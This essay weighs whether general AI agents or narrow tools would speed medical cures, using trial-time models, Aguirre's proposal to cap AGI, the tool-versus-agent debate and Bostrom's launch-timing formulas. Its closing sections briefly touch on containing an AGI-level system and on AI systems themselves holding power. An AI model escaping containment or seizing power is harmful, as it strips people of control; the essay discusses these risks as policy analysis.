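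In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei pointed out that somebody has to manufacture a cure, get it approved and deliver it, and that polio persists in remote places decades after the vaccine. In June, he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would "jam or overload" a regulatory process that typically takes seven or eight years. He wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some experiments. He also favours surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a blood marker, that predict whether patients will do better.

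### Javorsky's reply

The fullest reply is *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), which argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what blocks new cancer treatments. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which opposes building superintelligence.

She begins with estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals stayed roughly flat. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was about 20% in 2011 and is 21.9% now. This is her weakest argument. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but a larger and older population has kept total deaths from falling. The number of published papers is also a poor measure of how well anyone uses them, and if nobody can read them all, that is a reason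 to want an AI that can.

Her argument about data is stronger. Biology lacks the complete rules and instant results of chess, so a computer can't work out from first principles what a drug will do in a person and has to learn from measurements. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of measured protein shapes, and Transformer, an AI newsletter, points out that cancer has no equivalent. Javorsky adds that hospitals designed their records for billing, that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and that 97% of cures in mice fail in people. An AI trained on this literature would also learn its errors.

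She also argues that nobody can shorten the time a disease takes to develop. The COVID vaccine trials went quickly partly because an infection runs its course in about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases take decades.

Other obstacles come from money and rules. Researchers used AI to find halicin, an antibiotic, and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky blames this on the low profits from antibiotics. A cancer drug that works very well in 30% of patients can also fail a trial that measures the average benefit across all patients.

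She wants more money for the AI systems that already find targets, predict toxicity, detect cancer early and help run trials. She calls validating surrogate markers the most valuable technical problem in medicine, and it is also one of the reforms Amodei lists. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker takes a similar view. He told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

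### Faster experiments, with or without AI

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks that biology's main bottlenecks are slow experiments and poor measurements.

Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, can take a week. Part of that time is spent waiting for *E. coli* to grow, which divides about every 20 minutes. Using a species that divides every 9.4 minutes could save a day or two. Synthetic DNA cost about $20 a letter in 2000 and about 10 cents in 2024, but the price stopped falling around 2020. Scientists still have to test whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, because they can't reliably predict it.

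McCarty thinks people could solve these problems without AI, but probably faster with it. Better experiments would then produce the data to train better AI. He expects people to keep working in the laboratory for some time. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. A robot that followed the written procedure perfectly would have got the same bad result.

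A general agent has the clearest advantage over a data-analysis tool in this part of the process. It could choose more informative experiments, look for the cause of a strange result, or design a cheaper way to make DNA. If Javorsky's data problem comes partly from a lack of good experiments, it is partly a problem of intelligence. But some measurements take a fixed time. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company working on ageing, told Transformer that nobody can scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

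McCarty leaves clinical trials out of his essay, and they take most of the time.

### How much sooner one treatment could arrive

Suppose that researchers need 4 years to find a drug and that trials and approval take another 8, which is close to the usual pattern. If AI makes discovery *d* times as fast and trials *t* times as fast, the speed-up for the whole process is

S = (4 + 8) / (4/d + 8/t)

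| | Discovery | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.2 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Instant discovery, trials twice as fast | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |
| Tenfold speed-up | 0 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 10 |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Amodei mentioned it to Patel when explaining why AI's help with coding had so far sped up AI research only modestly. Even instant drug discovery would make the process only 1.5 times as fast if trials stayed the same. A tenfold speed-up would also require trials to be nearly seven times as fast, which means running them for every disease at close to the pace of the COVID vaccines.

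The result depends on which years are counted. The model leaves out the years of basic biology that come before anyone looks for a drug, which are the years Amodei most wants to shorten. The first medicine made with CRISPR gene editing, a treatment for sickle cell disease, was approved in late 2023, 36 years after scientists noticed the DNA repeats that CRISPR is named after. If AI had removed the first 25 years, the treatment would have arrived after 11, a speed-up of 3.3, which is much higher than 1.5 but still far below ten.

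### How many treatments could arrive together

Most drugs fail in trials, so a patient may have to wait through several failures. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts the success rate at about 10%. Suppose a company tests drugs for one disease one at a time, and a failure takes 4 years to show and a success takes 8. At a 10% success rate, the company should expect nine failures before its first success, so the average wait is 9 × 4 + 8 = 44 years. At 50%, it should expect one failure, and the average wait is 12 years.

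Testing drugs in parallel also shortens the wait. If ten drugs each have a 10% chance of working, testing them all at once gives a 65% chance of finding at least one that works within 8 years. But ten trials need about ten times as many patients, doctors and hospitals as one, and rare diseases don't have enough patients.

Amodei's forecast is about total progress, not the time each drug takes, so enough successes could in principle make up for slow trials. If discovery became instant today, patients would still get only the treatments already in development, at the usual rate, until the first new drugs finished their trials. The table shows how many times the usual number of treatments would have to arrive each year after that to meet his forecast within ten years.

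| Length of trials | For 50 years of progress | For 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 21 times | 46 times |
| 4 years | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 11 times |

If trials take 8 years, only those started in the first two years would finish before the deadline. Even if every drug worked, a tenfold improvement on today's success rate, companies would need to start 4.6 times as many trials as usual to reach 100 years of progress. With 1-year trials and a 50% success rate, they would need a little over twice the usual number. If the deadline were five years, the near end of the forecast, no new 8-year trial could finish in time.

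The table still understates how much slow trials delay progress, because it treats a century's worth of drugs as separate, when researchers learn from one generation of drugs how to design the next. A 10-year period has room for only one round of 8-year trials, but several rounds of 1-year trials. Small early trials can provide some of this learning sooner, and Teslo wants regulators to make them easier to start. She reports that companies can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast in Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified.

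### Drugs that work much better

The most promising way to shorten trials is to make better drugs. Suppose half the patients with some cancer die within a year. A trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group, or 3,120 in all, to have an 80% chance of showing that a new drug lowers the death rate to 45%. For a drug that lowered it to 10%, about 17 in each group would be enough. If hospitals can recruit 100 patients a month and follow each for a year, the first trial would take more than three and a half years and the second just over one.

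A trial of 34 people would not satisfy a regulator, because it provides very little evidence about safety. If none of the 17 treated patients had a serious side effect, the true rate could still be about one in six. Doctors might accept that uncertainty for a cancer that kills half its patients within a year, and keep watching for side effects after approval, but they could not accept it for a pill that healthy people take to prevent a disease.

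Teslo argues that better drugs do not automatically make trials faster, because a drug's chance of success is separate from the time needed to measure its effects. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and 83.7% of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. But those trials cost $500 million to $1 billion and follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are uncommon. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

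The osteoporosis drugs succeed often, but their trials are large because the difference in fractures between the treatment and control groups is small. If 1% of patients break a bone each year, a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs a trial of about 9,600 people for three years. A drug that prevented 90% from the first day would need about 2,100 people for one year. So Amodei is right that a large enough effect can shorten a trial, even for osteoporosis. But such a drug may be impossible, since falls and frailty also cause fractures however strong the bone is.

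Teslo is also a little unfair to Amodei. She says he predicted that trials would take one year, but in the interview Patel proposed that figure as a supposition. Amodei himself said trials would go much faster "but not infinitely fast".

A larger effect doesn't shorten a trial if the disease develops slowly. A drug that prevents dementia can't be shown to work in a year if the people taking it would not have developed dementia for another fifteen. Trials for such diseases have to use a surrogate endpoint, and validating one requires data from earlier trials that ran to the end. AI could search those data for good markers, but researchers often can't get access to them. According to Teslo, qualifying bone density as an endpoint in osteoporosis took 12 years because companies held the trial data separately, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the regulator's procedure was slow.

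Long trials also reduce the number of drugs that companies try. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early markers in blood cancer trials, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Faster trials would therefore lead to more drugs as well as earlier ones. If a better drug-discovery system produced thousands of good candidates for diseases whose trials nobody wants to pay for, those candidates would go untested.

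### What each argument leaves open

Most of Javorsky's obstacles hold back narrow tools as much as superintelligence. A drug designed by a specialised program has to wait for the same patients, be approved by the same regulator and make a profit in the same market. So her essay gives good reasons to doubt that most diseases will be cured within ten years, but it does not show that narrow tools would do as well as general agents.

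Her argument does imply a limit on how much time agents could save compared with tools. With 8-year trials, an agent that made discovery instant would bring a drug to patients only two years sooner than a specialised program that halved the discovery time. Agents would have a much larger advantage if they chose better targets, but it is unclear how many phase 2 failures a highly intelligent agent could have predicted from the existing evidence.

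Amodei also expects general AI to help by building better specialised tools like AlphaFold. If it does, patients might benefit from a narrow tool that people could not have built as quickly, or at all, without general AI.

Amodei's own forecast depends on steps that no AI has yet shortened. Nobody has used AI to produce a drug so effective that its trials took a year, or to replace a long trial with a simulation that regulators accept. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, and its own drug discovery, including for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The company began this work only months ago, so it is too early to see any effect on trial times. In August, Amodei conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, according to Transformer.

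AI can advance quickly in mathematics, where results don't need to be tested on patients. In 2026 AI settled several famous open problems, including the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic posted a five-page solution by its model Claude in early December, and proof-checking software has confirmed a formal version of it. In the model above, a proof is like a drug whose trials take almost no time, so the people who want the answer get nearly all of the gain from faster discovery.

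These results make Amodei's forecast about discovery more believable, since they show that AI can produce ideas that experts had missed for decades. They provide almost no evidence about his forecast for trials. Medicine also requires more than flawless reasoning, because a treatment can still fail in people if one of the assumptions about the body is wrong.

Some medical questions can be answered faster than others. Within weeks, a laboratory can test whether a designed protein binds its target, and a trial can show whether an antibiotic cures an infection. If greater intelligence speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, the first large gains should come in acute infections and fast-growing cancers, and the last in dementia and ageing.

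## What the evidence means for proposals to build tools and not AGI

Even if general agents would bring cures sooner, people would still have to decide whether earlier cures are worth the risks of building them. Aguirre thinks they are not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that even a large risk of extinction can be worth taking, because everyone now alive will otherwise die. Both arguments depend on how much medicine would improve without AGI.

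### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he calls closing the gates. They would do this mainly by controlling computing power, since only a few companies make the specialised chips that the largest AI systems need. Developers would have to report how much computation they use, and governments would cap the amount for training a model and for running it. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from that liability.

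*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, describes what companies could still build, including superhuman narrow systems, general systems at about human level, and "oracles" that answer questions without acting. Developers could also combine these into a larger system, as long as people could follow what it was doing. For example, a design could use half of its computing budget on a general model and the other half on making that model superhuman at a few tasks. If a system acts on its own, its makers would have to estimate how likely it is to fail and justify the estimate.

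Most of the medical AI in the earlier sections would pass these tests. The makers of the autonomous eye exam already publish its error rates, which would be harder to do for an agent that treats any complaint. The hardest cases are in research. Successors to the Claude agents that found a new enzyme system might well exceed a strict cap. If Aguirre's proposal delays new medicine, the delay will probably come from losing agents like these.

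Aguirre argues that tools can deliver "(almost) everything" people want from AI. He points out that many of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, are already narrow, and that people have barely begun to use the AI they have. Two of his other arguments would apply even if tools were much worse than AGI. The first is that cures would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse. The second is that people can wait to build AGI until they know how to do it safely, after which "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

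About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so more than a billion would die during a 20-year wait, before they could benefit. "Almost everyone" would benefit only if the count includes people who have not been born yet.

### Whether tools would stay tools

Aguirre's plan needs laws because companies and their customers may not be content with tools. People in AI safety have argued about this since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group for assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would also carry out the best option. Programmers can usually separate scoring options from acting on them, so Karnofsky thought they could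 leave out the second step, even in a very intelligent system.

Karnofsky also allowed for some autonomy. In his argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, developers could remove human review from particular data-collection steps once experience had shown they worked. Utah's contract with Doctronic takes a similar approach to prescription renewals.

The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will win out over tools because people want results more than advice, and because, by Amdahl's law, a human who approves every step limits how much faster the system can get. Human help can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

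Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. An agent can also choose not to act and work as a tool instead, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

The argument that agents are faster than tools fits prescription renewals well, since a physician's review limits how many the software can handle. It fits drug development less well, because clinical trials are the slowest step. The argument that agents are more intelligent is more relevant to drug discovery, where they could choose more informative experiments. But the claim that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool concerns an ideal agent, and regulators have to judge real ones. They can test a single-task device far more thoroughly than a general agent.

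By 2023, one commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate, because companies were turning language models into agents as fast as they could. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, gives the same commercial explanation. Penda's AI Consult supports part of Karnofsky's case, since it covers almost any complaint and only gives advice. A broad system can therefore work as a tool, but competition will push its makers to let it act.

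### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who will die without treatment and is considering an operation that may also be fatal. The paper does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence, and it considers only the interests of people alive today.

Its simplest model compares launching AGI now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that medicine after a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

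(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version of the formula is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each period. If life after AGI were twice as good, the threshold would rise to almost 99%. Bostrom also considers a case in which AGI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains unsolved. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, if life is no better than before.

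Few people would accept a 97% chance of death to raise their average lifespan. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so his later models give less weight to years in the distant future. With a discount of 3% a year, the 40 years count as 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, and the 1,400 years count as about 33. This lowers the highest acceptable chance of death from 97% to 44%.

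Launching now and never launching are not the only options. In the paper's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. Before that point, another year of safety research saves more life than ordinary deaths cost. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19%, so the best wait is a little over nine years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is best, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

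The model's estimate of deaths during a short wait is too high. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. The actual figure is 62 million, because most people are young enough that their risk of dying soon is small. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so half the model's rate, 1.25%, is a reasonable assumption for the next couple of decades. With that rate, the same formula gives a best wait of 15 years instead of nine, and a risk at launch of 10% instead of 19%.

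### How much good tools would change the calculation

Bostrom's first comparison assumes that people without AGI will have only the 40 years they can expect now, but Aguirre's alternative would give them much better tools. If tools raised remaining life expectancy to L years, the threshold would be 1 − L/1,400. The table extends Bostrom's formulas in this way, assuming that the extra years are available immediately. The last column uses his death rates and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

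| Years left with tools | Highest risk worth taking | The same, with a 3% discount | Best wait, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no gain) | 97% | 44% | 9 years |
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 13 years |
| 100 | 93% | 23% | 17 years |
| 200 | 86% | 12% | 24 years |
| 700 | 50% | 2% | 41 years |

Twenty extra years from tools barely change the first threshold, because 60 years is still small compared with 1,400. But they lengthen the best wait from nine years to 13, because people who are less likely to die each year lose less by waiting. Good tools therefore weaken the case for building AGI quickly much more than the case for building it at all.

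The result is very different if AGI would add only 20 years. Tools that delivered half of that gain would cut the threshold from 33% to 17% (1 − 50/60), and tools that delivered nine tenths of it would cut the threshold to about 3%.

If Aguirre's "(almost) everything" means that tools would deliver nine tenths of the health gain, then by these figures the highest risk worth taking is about 10%, even if AGI would bring lifespans of 1,400 years. But someone who thinks tools can cure many diseases without stopping ageing should expect them to deliver far less than nine tenths of that gain.

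### Whether tools could stop ageing

The trials in the earlier sections provide little evidence on this. They measured outcomes such as deaths in hospital, blood sugar and lung capacity, usually over weeks or months, and none tested a treatment for ageing.

An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a treatment that halved the death rate at every age would make people live about eight years longer. The best hospital alerts cut deaths by about 15%, and cutting the death rate by that much at every adult age would add less than two years. To add 20 years, medicine would have to cut the death rate by about four fifths at every age. A lifespan of 1,400 years would require the risk of death to stop rising with age.

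Better delivery of existing medicine can't halt or reverse ageing, so someone would have to discover how to do it. Ageing probably involves many biological targets at once, and neither specialised models nor general agents have yet shown that they can choose the right ones. A superintelligence might be able to, and so might researchers with specialised tools, given more time.

Bostrom writes that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best date for launching AGI "out considerably". He says these treatments could come from weaker AI, from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment, or from ordinary research. He thinks this is more likely if AGI is still several decades away.

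The treatments could affect the decision before they exist. In one of the paper's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years at today's rate, because five years would pass at that rate and 45 at a tenth of it. Most people then alive would live to see the launch, and safety researchers would have 50 years to work.

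But slower ageing doesn't always justify a long wait in Bostrom's models. When he assumes that death rates fall to their lowest level as soon as AGI becomes possible, the best pause lengthens only modestly at a 3% discount rate but much more at 1.5%, especially if the initial risk is high. Even if nobody died, he thinks launching AGI could eventually be best, because life after it might be much better.

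Research on ageing has value under both views. For Aguirre, it would reduce what people give up by not building AGI, and for Bostrom, it would reduce what they give up through a careful launch, whether or not the research used advanced AI.

### The gap between a launch and a treatment

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. In his models, however, the death rate falls as soon as AGI launches. A drug designed by a superintelligence would face the same trials unless regulators accepted a substitute.

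Suppose the death rate stays the same for eight years after a successful launch, about as long as trials and approval usually take. Life expectancy after the launch falls from 1,400 years to about 1,150, because roughly a fifth of the model's population dies before the treatments arrive. The threshold falls only from 97.1% to 96.5%, and to 95% with a 20-year gap. The best time to launch doesn't change much either, because each year of waiting postpones the treatments by a year, whatever the gap.

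The gap matters far more to people who are already old or ill. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 500 million people would die in those eight years, and a launch today would save none of them. The daily deaths are a reason to launch now only if treatments follow quickly.

A small, short trial might be enough to show that the kind of treatment Bostrom has in mind works. About one in 20 people aged 80 dies each year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of a 20-year-old, a one-year trial with 200 treated and 200 untreated 80-year-olds would probably see about ten deaths in the untreated group and none in the treated group. A trial that small could miss serious side effects, and confirming a 1,400-year life expectancy would take a very long time. Still, dying patients would have good reason to take the treatment once the one-year results were in.

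If the gap between the launch and the treatments is long, researchers could do some of the work before the launch. They could use existing tools to test early anti-ageing drugs, find markers that predict survival and enrol hospitals for trials. If this cut an eight-year gap by four years, delaying the launch by four years would cause no extra deaths, because the treatments would arrive on the same date. Meanwhile, a 20% risk that fell by 10% a year would drop to 13%. Aguirre's tools would then complement Bostrom's launch by reducing the deaths caused by delaying it.

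### People and preferences outside the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to counting only people alive today. Bostrom helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom notes that he found in an earlier article that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. Häggström calls the statement limiting the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while they influence policy.

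Another extension of the model shows that the restriction can make a large difference. Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity will survive if nobody builds AGI. Without a discount, the threshold is then 1,360/(1,400 + W). If the average person values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years they have left, the threshold falls only slightly, from 97% to 94%. With a 3% discount, it falls from 44% to 28%. Without a discount, W would have to be more than 12,000 years to bring the threshold below 10%.

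A moderate concern for future generations therefore doesn't overturn the first result by itself, though it matters a good deal to anyone who discounts the future. A longtermist would set W enormously high and accept almost no risk. Bostrom would dispute the assumption that humanity is otherwise safe, since he expects other technologies to become more dangerous. If AGI reduced those dangers, a high W could also be a reason to build it.

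In the forum discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection that living people want things a count of their healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that continues after them, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour a later launch, but that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside for possible future work.

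Other critics in the discussion thought the starting point was indefensible. One compared it to the outlook of a person who would kill others to stay alive. Bostrom answered that he sees the view as only one component of a more complicated morality, and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they were serving their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that governments do plan far ahead, for instance when they bury nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if everyone alive died peacefully. Both claims can be true, because a government can give future people much less weight than present ones and still care a great deal whether future people exist.

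The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of a failed AGI launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it.

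Consent would be hard to obtain partly because people's interests differ. By the formula with a 3% discount, a person with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 78%, while a person with 60 years left should accept at most 34%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should favor the interests of the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. But they gain only if the treatments reach them. In his models, everyone gets the longer life after a successful launch, but the history of medicine suggests that poor patients could wait decades for treatment.

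In Bostrom's model, a launch also succeeds if nobody dies and medicine improves. Many of Aguirre's fears are about such outcomes, where people survive but a few companies, or the AI systems themselves, hold all the power. Someone who considers that future worse than an ordinary lifespan would accept much less risk, and the formula can represent this only by giving life after AGI a low value.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support moving faster. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the argument in his newsletter *Import AI 445* as "so we should go for it", although he included the paper's caution that a pause might make sense near the end. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

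### When to pause

Bostrom's rough practical guide is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, whereas Aguirre would stop before anyone builds it. Bostrom argues that researchers would learn more about safety during that pause than during an equally long one now, because they could study the actual system.

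Bostrom also lists ways in which an early pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress would be sudden and more dangerous when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. Badly written rules might slow useful applications, including medical ones, without reducing the danger. Aguirre's protections for limited systems are meant to avoid that last problem, but they would work only if regulators could tell safe tools from unsafe ones without long delays.

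A late pause requires a company to contain an AGI-level system and hold back while rivals catch up. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company acting alone could not pause for long without losing its lead. Aguirre's earlier stop avoids the containment problem but needs governments to agree on limits and enforce them for much longer.

In the meantime, scientists under Aguirre's plan would have specialised models and general systems of limited ability. Under Bostrom's, they might also use a contained AGI to suggest drug targets, with people running the experiments and trials. This could deliver part of AGI's medical benefit before its full release, if researchers could check the suggestions and containment held.
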